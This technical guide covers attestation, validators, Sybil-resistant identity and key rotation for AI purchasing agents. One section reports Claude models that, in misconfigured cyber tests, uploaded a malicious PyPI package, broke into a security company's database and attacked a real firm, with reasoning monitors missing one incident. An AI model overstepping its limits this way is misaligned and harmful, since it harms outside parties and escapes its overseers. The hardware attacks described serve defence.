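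For these chips, requiring recent firmware no longer protects the bank. Each chip has its own seed, so extracting one doesn't expose the others, but a forger needs only one. A firmware update cannot replace the seed, so a compromised processor stays compromised even after its owner sells it. The bank could refuse reports from Milan chips, or accept them only from specific chips whose history it trusts. Shen and Qin's suggested repairs include write-protecting the fuses in new hardware and mixing a hash of the firmware into the keys, as DICE does. With the second repair, AMD could no longer issue several releases under one version number.

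### Honest machines that answer for dishonest ones

In a relay attack, a machine the attacker controls receives the verifier's challenge and forwards it to an uncompromised machine. Including the agent's public key in the report stops the simplest version, as long as the uncompromised machine's software never signs anything for outside parties. It doesn't help when the verifier combines reports from several pieces of hardware, because the attacker can collect each report from a different machine.

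An attacker can combine genuine reports from two different computers, which Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. Suppose the bank requires a TDX report to show what software is running and a TPM quote to show that the server belongs to a cloud provider. A fraudster could run the virtual machine on a server in a basement and forward the TPM's part of the exchange to a rented server in the provider's data centre. The TDX report would then describe the basement server, and the TPM quote would describe the rented one.

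The server can link them by adding the TPM's public attestation key, A, to the nonce N and the agent's public key P in the TDX report:

D = SHA-512(N | P | A)

The verifier then accepts a TPM quote only if key A was used to sign it. Rezabek and colleagues add two more links. The provider's TPM will use its key only if the host started with approved software, and the verifier compares measurements that should appear in both reports. A time limit makes a long detour easier to notice. They proved the design secure in a formal model, assuming that the hardware keys are safe and the provider is honest about its machines.

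### Why the vendors leave physical security to the operator

Intel and AMD do not treat vulnerability to interposers as a flaw they should fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says they are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware.

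That expectation is reasonable for a large cloud provider, with its armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An attacker would have to carry the equipment in, attach it to a working server and get the results out, and several people would probably know about it. The provider would also risk a business worth far more than one customer's secrets. However, the Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that rogue employees, technicians and law enforcement could get the brief access required, and that someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

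An ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP report does not include the machine's location. A genuine processor in a garage produces the same kind of report as one in a guarded data centre, so the verifier cannot tell whether the machine is physically secure, as the vendors assume.

### Checking where the machine is

Proof of Cloud is a general name for evidence that a protected workload runs on hardware in a known data centre. It can take several forms:

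| Check | Who vouches for the machine | What it adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership endorsement | The owner or someone acting for it, usually a cloud provider | A signed link between the machine's identifier and its owner | No evidence about the host's software |
| Linked TPM report | The provider, by certifying the TPM | Evidence of the host's software as well as its owner | Few providers offer the necessary access |
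| Human witnesses | People who have verified the hardware | Evidence about a machine whose provider won't sign anything | Someone has to check each processor |
| List of approved chips | Whoever maintains the list | Rejection of every unknown processor | Someone has to investigate each chip and keep the list current |

Intel is developing the first of these. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named owner. Intel's reports already include this identifier. If the company's server reports identifier 7A and the cloud provider has signed a statement that 7A is its machine, the bank can match the report to the statement. A forger who has stolen a key from a basement server can't claim 7A, because Intel's certificate for that key contains a different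 identifier.

The bank must still decide whose signatures to accept. The company could sign an endorsement for a server in its own office, which would be true but useless as evidence against the company. The format also has no way to cancel an individual endorsement. Bronk and colleagues advise short validity periods, although Intel's tool defaults to five years. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so the old endorsements no longer apply to it, but the owner has to remember to do the reset before selling the machine.

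Availability varies between providers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by someone at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, compared them in 2026. Microsoft's Azure signed evidence that a virtual machine was on its hardware. Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines had no equivalent, though Google was reportedly working on one. Amazon's Nitro combines the measurement and Amazon's endorsement in one signed document, but it does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access. An industry alliance, also named Proof of Cloud, had only its human-witness level in operation and no public register that outsiders could search.

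The attacks had already changed how the affected blockchain networks admit members. In that comparison, every network that published a response required more than a valid attestation report to join, through entry controls it either already had or added. Secret Network, for example, admits machines hosted on Azure automatically and requires approval for others.

### When the agent's operator is the adversary

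Location checks are most useful when a dishonest operator rents its server from an honest provider. The operator controls the agent but can't reach the memory slots, so it would need an accomplice in the data centre to attach an interposer. An operator that owns the server can attach one whenever it likes. A report from that server still helps protect the operator against outsiders who break into the host's software, but it gives a relying party little protection against the operator.

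The purchasing company has no obvious reason to fool its own bank, because the agent spends the company's own money. It might have a reason if the bank reimburses wrongful payments only when approved software made them. Its suppliers are more exposed. If they install the company's price-list packages because they trust an attestation that an approved program built them, the company could forge the attestation and put malware on their machines. Having to buy $1,000 of equipment for the forgery would not deter the company if the suppliers' data were worth more.

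Even with a location check, a provider can collude with the operator. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a provider that hands endorsed machines to an accomplice without resetting them. A stolen machine also keeps its identifier and can keep producing acceptable reports until its endorsement expires or the provider removes it. Flashbots runs BuilderNet and helped develop the linked TPM design, so it has an interest in these checks, but it is open about their limits.

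A hostile provider may not need to extract a key. An ownership endorsement does not cover the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, so a provider could modify the hypervisor to spy on the agent through side channels. Linking the TPM's report makes such a change visible if the measurements cover the altered part. Shen and Qin cite an attack in which the host injected code into a virtual machine through configuration tables that the launch measurement left out. The report's measurements were correct, but the machine was no longer the one the customer had approved. A government could also order a provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer.

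### What a relying party can notice

A software flaw usually leads to an update, and later attestation reports show whether a machine has installed it. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes this process for the company's processors. But copying a key with an interposer doesn't change any version number. A report forged with that key has a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurements, so repeating the checks doesn't expose it.

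Any clues are more likely to come from the circumstances. The bank could look for:

- the same chip identifier behind several agents that are supposed to run on separate servers
- a network address outside the data centre named in the endorsement
- a chip identifier that changes when the company has not announced a move
- answers that take longer than usual, which may indicate a relay

All of these signs also have innocent explanations. Providers move customers between machines, and networks slow down. A careful forger can avoid most of the signs by using one stolen key for one agent and sending its traffic through a rented server in the right data centre.

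The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is weak reassurance, because a relying party that accepted a forged report would usually have no reason to investigate. The first sign of an attack might be a payment that the approved software could not have made, or an interposer that a technician finds months later.

The bank should therefore store the full report and chip identifier with each approval. If the provider later finds that someone tampered with a server, the bank can search for every decision that relied on that server. Until then, the mandate's limits cap the loss.

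## Obtaining attestations from independent validators

The purchasing company can prove much about its agent with its own keys and hardware, but a new supplier has little reason to take the company's word for the rest and may want an independent validator to check it. Auditors, certificate authorities and cloud providers can all do this, and some blockchain projects let anyone who posts a deposit act as a validator.

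### What a validator can check

| Claim | Evidence the validator needs | How long the result stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds this key | A signature on a fresh random number | Minutes |
| The key sits in hardware | A hardware attestation for the key, with the maker's certificates | Years, unless someone finds a flaw in the device |
| The agent runs this software | A fresh hardware attestation and a list of expected measurements | Until the next restart or update, often hours or days |
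| This company answers for the agent | An entry in a company register, and confirmation from someone with authority there | About a year, or until the company changes hands |
| The agent has behaved well | Records of payments, deliveries and disputes from the agent's customers | Until the model, prompt or owner changes |

The bank itself should check possession of the key, because a validator's answer is out of date within minutes. Validators are more useful for claims about the company and its record, where the evidence is scattered among public offices and other businesses.

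To confirm which company answers for the agent, a validator could:

1. Find the company in the official register.
2. Contact it at the address in the register, ignoring any address in the application.
3. Ask an officer of the company to confirm the hash of the root public key.
4. Have the root key sign a certificate that contains the company's registration number and a random number from the validator.
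5. Sign a statement with the registration number, the key's hash, the evidence, the date of the check and an expiry date.

A fraudster who impersonates the company fails at step 3, because the officer doesn't recognise the key. A company that claims somebody else's key fails at step 4. The validator should keep its notes, which may later help the company restore a lost identity.

Each statement should cover a single claim. If a validator attested to both the company's registration and the running software in one statement, that statement would expire at the next software update, and the company would have to pay for another registration check.

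### A known developer and wrong conduct

A relying party that confirms who built and runs an agent knows whom to hold responsible, but not what the agent will do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was instructed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

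Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to open an account at PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The company had the same name as the fictional target, so the model assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it.

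Anthropic had developed and was running these models, so there was no doubt about who was responsible. PyPI saw only a throwaway account. With a verified identity, it would have known whom to contact, but the package would have been just as malicious.

Test results were no better as a guide. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious, because none of its tests had combined mixed signs that the model was in a simulation with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A validator could have truthfully signed the earlier test results, but a relying party would have been wrong to treat them as a guarantee about untested situations or the next version of the model.

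The same caution applies to a record of good work. If a validator reviews 1,000 of the purchasing agent's payments and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This bound holds only for invoices like the ones it reviewed, so it doesn't cover the different kind that a fraudster will send.

A validator also shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its conduct. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had carried out the attacks largely because they believed they were in a simulation. It now considers that conclusion too strong. It also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. For the purchasing agent, the bank's payment records are better evidence than the agent's log of why it paid.

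Outside scrutiny helped uncover the fourth incident. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that also involved internet access. Staff found them, including the one containing that incident, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interview employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the access to internal systems and the questions it raises about independent oversight. METR needs deep access to judge conduct, but it can extend the investigation only with Anthropic's consent.

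### Requiring three validators out of five

A supplier can reduce its dependence on any one validator by accepting a claim only if three out of five named validators have signed it. Suppose each validator wrongly approves a false claim 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three approve is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.86%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three or four validators from five.

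Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that some common fault makes all five approve the claim. The false claim then passes with probability

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8%, more than three times as often. The common fault causes about 70% of these false approvals. The table compares other rules, assuming that each validator also wrongly refuses 10% of true claims.

| Approvals required | False claim passes, independent mistakes | False claim passes, with a 2% common fault | True claim fails, independent mistakes |
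|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 2.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 41% |
| 7 of 13 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.01% |

Neither a stricter rule nor a larger panel reduces false approvals below 2%. Requiring unanimity is an especially bad trade-off because it rejects 41% of honest applicants. Once a supplier has a few validators, it gains more by making them less alike than by adding more.

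The supplier also has to name the five validators in advance. If it could approach 20 and show only the approvals, a false claim would receive at least three approvals 32% of the time.

### Why validators fail together

| What the validators share | How one fault misleads them all |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | A flaw in the chips lets an attacker give every validator the same convincing hardware evidence |
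| Cloud provider | An insider at the provider can tamper with all their servers |
| Software | All five use the same verifier, and it has a bug |
| Funder | A single investor or large customer can put pressure on all of them |
| Evidence | All five read the same false entry in a company register |

For example, Sokolov discovered a software fault in Project Veraison. Five validators using the affected TPM module without a nonce check of their own would all have accepted the same old quote. Every validator that follows the usual checks also accepts forged hardware reports. Anthropic's incidents had a shared cause too, because one outside partner had built all four evaluations.

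The supplier can ask validators to disclose their owners, main customers, hardware, software and sources of evidence. It might then choose one that checks the company register, another that visits the premises, and a third that contacts the company's bank.

The supplier can also measure how often validators fail together by submitting applications it knows to be false. If two validators each wrongly approve 10% of these applications and their mistakes are independent, both should approve about one in 100. If they both approve eight in 100, they are mostly making the same mistakes, and the supplier should treat them as little more than one validator.

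### The price of a false approval

The calculation above covers honest mistakes. Suppose a fraudster wants to pose as the purchasing company and obtain €50,000 of steel on credit. A validator that sells its approval risks losing a deposit S and future profits V. If q is the chance that someone discovers the fraud, a validator that cares only about money will accept a bribe larger than

q(S + V)

With a 20% chance of discovery, a €10,000 deposit and €30,000 of future profits, bribing one validator costs €8,000. Three approvals cost €24,000, so the fraudster still makes €26,000. The supplier could limit the credit to less than €24,000. Otherwise each validator would need a deposit of about €53,000 to make the bribes cost as much as the steel.

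A deposit protects less when it covers many claims. If each false approval carries an independent 20% risk of discovery, a validator that sells ten has an 89% chance of being caught, but it can lose its €40,000 deposit only once. Its expected loss is about €3,570 per approval, less than half the previous price.

Someone also has to prove the fraud before anyone can take the deposit. This is easy if a validator has signed two contradictory statements, and harder if the dispute is about who really controls a company. The chance of discovering a forged hardware report may be close to zero.

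Some blockchain schemes do without a judge by rewarding validators that agree with the majority. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described an attack on such schemes that may cost the attacker nothing. Suppose a validator earns 10 for agreeing with the majority. The attacker promises 11 to any validator that approves a false claim and ends up in the minority.

| | Most others refuse the claim | Most others approve it |
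|---|---|---|
| The validator refuses | 10 | 0 |
| The validator approves | 11, from the attacker | 10 |

Approving pays more in both cases. If every validator follows that reasoning, they all approve, nobody is in the minority, and the attacker pays no bribes. The validators have to believe the promise, but the attacker can make it credible by writing it into a program that pays automatically. A scheme that can check approvals against outside evidence is less vulnerable, because it can punish a majority that was wrong.

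A fraudster who already controls three of the five validators under different names does not need to bribe anyone. This is a Sybil attack, in which one controller creates many identities that pass for independent parties.

### Who pays the validator

The company that wants an approval usually pays for it, as website owners pay certificate authorities. A validator that refuses too many applicants may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

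An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a validator's independence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things together, so the effect of payment alone is unclear.

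Banks and suppliers could set up a similar fund for agents and assign validators at random, which would also stop applicants from shopping around for a validator. But some might refuse to contribute, because they would benefit from checks that the others paid for. An insurer that covers wrongful payments could pay for the checks instead, since it loses money when a validator approves a fraud.

### DigiNotar and public certificate logs

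One compromised validator can do a lot of damage. In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs and had passed regular audits, but the attacker controlled the servers that sent requests to the HSMs.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google certificate and did not warn the public. In August someone used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. An Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser exposed the fraud by reporting a warning. Chrome had shown the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of issuers allowed to certify Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers,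 and the company went bankrupt in September.

Owners of other sites had no such list and no way to find out what certificates existed in their names. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013. An issuer sends each new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

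A log arranges its certificates in a tree of hashes so that its operator cannot quietly remove one. For four certificates a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is essentially

H( H(H(a) | H(b)) | H(H(c) | H(d)) )

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and H(H(a) | H(b)). Anyone can use these and c to compute the top hash and check that it matches the one the operator signed. For a log with a billion certificates, this proof needs only about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The operator can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so people have to compare the signed top hashes they receive.

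Validators of agents could log their statements in the same way, and suppliers could refuse any statement that isn't in a log. The purchasing company would then find out if a validator had linked its name to a fraudster's key. If the logs included refusals as well as approvals, a supplier could see that an applicant had approached 20 validators.

A log records what validators signed, whether or not it was true. A false statement in the log goes unnoticed unless someone is looking for it. Google was watching for false Google certificates, but nobody watches for statements about a company that a fraudster has just invented.

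### Three registries on a blockchain

Identities and reviews are both easy to create under the proposed Ethereum standard ERC-8004, which defines three registries. The Identity Registry links each agent's token to a file describing its services, the Reputation Registry stores ratings from the agent's customers, and the Validation Registry records independent checks of the agent's work. A validator could put down a deposit and repeat the work, supply a mathematical proof, or use a trusted execution environment (TEE).

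In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every event from the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from their launch in January and February until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents. They could not study the Validation Registry because they found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the main networks. Users therefore had only customer ratings to judge agents by.

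| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
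| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study's abstract describes the listed services as "live", but the count covers services that a file declares, so the number of working agents may be lower still. Many registrations were empty, including the 53% of Ethereum agents that had never linked to any file. Ownership was concentrated, with 1% of wallets holding 58.5% of Ethereum's agents. Some of this concentration arises because platforms register agents in bulk for their users. For example, one account on Base passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 tokens it had received.

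### How the study identified Sybils

The Reputation Registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can put a few cents in a new wallet and submit the rating from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing the first payment into each reviewer's wallet. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked groups across the three blockchains when the same wallet address appeared on more than one. They did not count smart contracts as first funders, because many unrelated people can receive money through the same contract.

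Wallets funded from the same source may have different owners, because a cryptocurrency exchange may be the first funder of thousands of strangers' wallets, and a platform may fund its users' wallets. An attacker can also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. The percentages are therefore estimates, and the one for BNB Smart Chain is based on only 76 reviewers.

Reviewers' behaviour supports the finding for the largest groups. Wallets in these groups rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, flagged reviewers typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

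On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a payment record nor a link to a task as evidence of a real transaction. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made a relevant type of payment to anyone.

### What a forged reputation costs

The registry calculates a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. To move an agent's average from m to a target τ when it already has n ratings, an attacker can submit one rating of

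v = (n + 1)τ − nm

For an agent with four ratings that average 80, a single rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130 raises the average to 90. Having many honest ratings offers little protection. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

If the registry capped each rating at 100, the attacker in the small example would need four ratings instead of one, which would cost about one cent in total on Base. Among agents scored on a 0–100 scale, the typical agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

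Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that they could trace to it, about 259 times the cost of a rating. These sums are tiny, and the study did not test whether anyone lost money because of false ratings. It does show that a supplier should not use these scores to decide how much credit to give. A lasting identity deters cheating only if customers can tell whether a good record was bought.

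Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a payment. Each has a weakness when used alone. The median is reliable only while fewer than half of an agent's ratings are false, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings on Base. An attacker can also pay its own agent and get the money back, so requiring a payment adds little more than transaction fees to the cost of a false rating. The researchers therefore also suggest limiting the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder, and making a rating cost more when more money depends on it.

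### Requiring a device for every identity

Another approach is to make identities expensive. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry in which an agent's identity depends on a physical security device. Drake runs 1id.com, a company that registers agents this way. The proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it.

A single registry operator would keep the central database, and competing registrars would check each agent's hardware and enter the results. The registry has five levels:

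| Level | Where the key is | Does each identity need another physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A secure enclave in a processor | No |
| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

For a TPM, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and computes a hash of the endorsement key. The registry rejects a hash that already belongs to another identity. The link is permanent, so an owner with a bad reputation cannot wipe the computer and register it again under a new identity.

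In April, Drake wrote that "creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices", which would make large-scale fraud economically infeasible. The May version of the proposal left ways around this requirement. A device could register again in a separate namespace, and anyone with an internet domain could run a namespace. Many TPMs also have two certified endorsement keys, one for RSA and one for elliptic curves. The May procedure hashed whichever key the agent presented, so one chip could have produced two identities.

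The October version closes both gaps. It has a single production namespace, and registrars accept only one specified RSA key from each TPM. It also claims scarcity only for the two levels that use physical devices. Even at those levels, a manufacturer could certify a new key for an old chip, and Drake now says the system does not rely "on a fixed ratio of identities to devices".

Giving each of the roughly 2,800 flagged reviewers on Base its own device would have cost about $14,000 with $5 TPM chips or $140,000 with $50 security tokens. At the median fee, their ratings cost about $300. Requiring hardware would therefore have made this kind of manipulation unprofitable for most agents on Base, but the price of one device would not deter a fraudster who expects to steal €50,000 of steel with one new identity.

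Some attackers would not have to buy computers. Malware with administrator rights on 10,000 office computers could try to register all their TPMs. Because registrations are permanent, the real owners could not then use those chips for their own agents. A company that recycles old computers could also collect many unused identities cheaply.

**Virtual TPMs.** A cloud provider can create virtual TPMs in software for almost nothing, so the registry's protection depends on registrars telling them apart from physical ones. In the May version, Drake described a test service with just over 20 identities and listed a VMware virtual TPM under the top level, although the proposal's rules assigned it to a lower one. This may have been a slip, but a registrar that made the same mistake would give an attacker unlimited top-level identities. The October version explicitly bars virtual TPMs from the top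 level.

One TPM can support only one top-level identity, however many agents the computer runs. If the purchasing company ran 200 separate agents on a server, it would also need 199 security tokens, or it would have to accept a lower level for most of the agents. On a rented virtual machine, it might have no access to a physical TPM. Several programs can also share one identity by taking turns using the same key. A hundred top-level identities therefore show that somebody has used a hundred devices, but not that there are a hundred agents or owners.

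A dishonest registrar can avoid all these limits by inventing hashes for devices that don't exist, which the central database would accept because nobody had used them before. Drake acknowledges that the database cannot limit this damage, and proposes to accredit and audit registrars and remove the dishonest ones, though DigiNotar had also passed its audits. Crypt Inc. operated both the test registrar and the two services that Drake listed in May as relying on it, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would work among unrelated parties.

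### Limiting what extra identities can gain

A supplier can also accept that some identities will be false and limit how much they can take. *AgentValve* (October 2026), which still relies on Xiong and colleagues' measurements, points out that a reputation score does not limit losses. An agent that bases a payment directly on a high score could lose any amount.

The paper instead limits how much agents trust each other. Suppose the purchasing company is willing to risk €1,000 on agent A, and A is willing to risk €200 on agent B. If B is dishonest, it can create 1,000 false agents that vouch for each other for millions of euros, but together they can still gain no more than €200 from the company through A, because A's limit for B caps the company's trust in all of them.

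This works without special hardware or a way to spot Sybils, but an honest newcomer has to find someone willing to take a risk on it. The ceiling also rises whenever an honest agent trusts another of the attacker's identities. If A gave 50 of these identities a €200 limit each, the attacker could take the company's full €1,000, so A needs a total limit for newcomers as well as a limit for each one.

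## Replacing, revoking and recovering keys

The purchasing agent's name should last for years, but its keys will need replacing because devices fail, people who know a PIN leave the company, thieves steal keys, and researchers break algorithms. If the name is a hash of the root key, a new root key means a new name, and the bank cannot tell whether the new name belongs to the same agent or an impostor. A lasting name therefore needs a rule that determines which key currently belongs to it. Anyone who can satisfy that rule, including a thief, controls the identity.

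### Three ways to keep a name while changing its key

An authority can assign the agent's name and record the agent's current key. If the company uses a SPIFFE name, it does this itself, since its issuer decides which keys to certify. Drake's registry lets an agent register several devices under one permanent name. The agent adds a device by signing with one it has already registered, so a thief who can use a registered device could also add another.

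A signed history lets an owner replace keys without relying on an authority. The first entry lists a key, and each later entry names a new key and is signed with the old one. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) explains that a thief who steals the current key can sign a valid replacement before the owner notices the theft. The thief then either takes over the name or creates a second history that looks as valid as the owner's.

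KERI's answer is pre-rotation, in which each entry also commits to the hash of the next key.

| Method | What a thief with the current key can do | How the owner regains control |
|---|---|---|
| Name assigned by an authority | Sign as the agent, and change the record if the authority accepts the current key as proof | Convince the authority |
| Signed history | Sign as the agent, and replace the owner's key | Needs another key with higher priority, or an outside judge |
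| Pre-rotation | Sign as the agent, but not replace the key | Publish the next key |

### How pre-rotation works

The owner creates two key pairs at the start, publishes the first public key, K₀, and publishes only a hash of the second, K₁. In the simplest case the history looks like this:

| Entry | Current key | Commitment | Signed with the private half of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K₀ | H(K₁) | K₀ |
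| 1 | K₁ | H(K₂) | K₁ |
| 2 | K₂ | H(K₃) | K₂ |

The bank hashes the K₁ it finds in entry 1 and compares the result with the commitment in entry 0. A thief who steals the first private key cannot write entry 1, because that requires a key pair whose public half hashes to H(K₁). The owner can write entry 1 without the first private key, so the method also works if that key is lost. The name can be a hash of entry 0, which never changes.

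The next private key stays in a safe until the owner needs it. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) suggests using such keys only for rotation and signing everyday messages with separate keys. A company could then keep the rotation keys itself, let a cloud provider hold the signing keys, and change providers without the old one's cooperation.

A thief might steal an old rotation key years later and write a different version of entry 1. KERI requires everyone to keep the first version they saw. This protects a bank that has the original entry, or can get it from independent parties that keep copies, but not a new supplier whose only source is the thief.

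Stealing the next key before the owner has used it is much worse, because the thief can publish the next entry, commit to another key and keep the name permanently. KERI's partial remedy is delegation, which requires every change to the agent's keys to have a matching entry in the company's own history. A thief would then have to compromise the company's keys as well as the agent's, and the company can usually reverse a fraudulent change to the agent's keys.

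Hiding the next public key also helps if someone learns to calculate private keys from public ones, a current concern for 256-bit curves. The attacker could forge signatures with K₀ but could not calculate the private key for K₁ until the owner reveals its public key. In the entry that reveals it, the owner can also switch to a post-quantum signing key, so the attacker would have only the moments before that entry spreads to break K₁.

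Most banks accept certificates and have no software for reading KERI histories, but the company can still borrow the idea. It can make a second root key at the key ceremony, give the bank a hash of its public key, and keep that public key secret until it has to replace the first root.

### Procedures for four events

**Routine rotation of the payments key.** The company needs a short overlap so that payments don't stop:

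1. Create the new key in the cloud key service and certify it with the intermediate key.
2. Have the finance manager sign a new mandate, because the old one contains the old key's hash. The €50,000 monthly limit must cover both keys together.
3. Ask the bank to register the new key beside the old one, and make a small test payment.
4. Switch the agent to the new key, and look for programs that still use the old one.
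5. Have the bank remove the old key, then destroy it.

Software should do most of this on a schedule and alert someone if a key is still active after its planned retirement date.

**If the payments key is stolen,** the company should call the bank and block the key at once, even though payments will stop, rather than let the old and new keys both work for a time. It should then revoke the certificate and mandate. Before creating a new key, it has to find out how the thief got in and rebuild the affected server, or the thief may steal the replacement too. It should also review every payment since the last date it is sure the key was safe.

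A warning signed with a stolen root key is useless, because the thief can sign messages too. The company has to reach the bank and suppliers through contacts they already trust. The bank then stops accepting the old root, checks the second root against the hash on file, and accepts new certificates signed by it. The company can keep domain keys that it generated independently, as long as it checks them against its own records to exclude any that the thief certified. If it computed the domain keys from a root secret that has leaked, it must replace them all. A company with no second root has to prove its identity again from scratch, as it did to its first validator.

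**Loss of a device.** If a TPM holding a domain key breaks, the company certifies a new key in another device. If the root's HSM breaks, the company restores the backup and existing certificates continue to work. If a device is missing rather than broken, the company follows the theft procedure, although tamper resistance and a PIN should delay any misuse of the key.

In Drake's registry, an owner who loses one device can use another registered device to add a replacement, and the registrar disables the lost one. If the owner has no other registered device, the identity is permanently lost. Drake chose this so that an impostor can't take over an identity by claiming to have lost its hardware. An owner can also irreversibly lock an identity to a single chip, in which case the identity is lost if the chip fails.

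### When a new version number is enough

A company that derives its keys can replace one by changing the label:

old seed = HMAC(PRK, "purchasing/payments/ML-DSA-87/v1" | 1)

new seed = HMAC(PRK, "purchasing/payments/ML-DSA-87/v2" | 1)

A thief who stole only the v1 seed cannot compute the v2 seed without PRK, the secret that HKDF extracts from the root. The company still has to certify the new public key. It also has to revoke the old one, because changing the label from v1 to v2 doesn't stop anyone from accepting the old key.

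If the root secret has leaked, the thief can compute PRK and then v2, v3 and every later version, so the company needs a new root, as in Wang's ACE-GF. Keeping the labels secret would add little protection, since a thief can guess that v3 follows v2. The company could still keep the name through an authority or a pre-rotated history, but only if the replacement key came from a different secret.

### The Microsoft key that should have been retired

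The best-documented case of failed rotation is the theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group used the key to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

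Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It rotated the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, but stopped rotating them in 2021 after that process contributed to a major cloud outage. Its business accounts already had automatic rotation, but its consumer accounts did not yet. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for old keys. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it, or set up such an alert.

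A second mistake made the theft far more damaging. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's software did not properly distinguish consumer keys from business keys, so the forged tokens also opened government mailboxes. A bank could make the same mistake by accepting a payment signed with the purchasing agent's email key because the agent's email and payment keys have certificates from the same issuer.

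Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program fails. It later found no dump that contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Rotating the key would have cut off the thieves even though no one knew how they got in, but they could have stolen the next key the same way.

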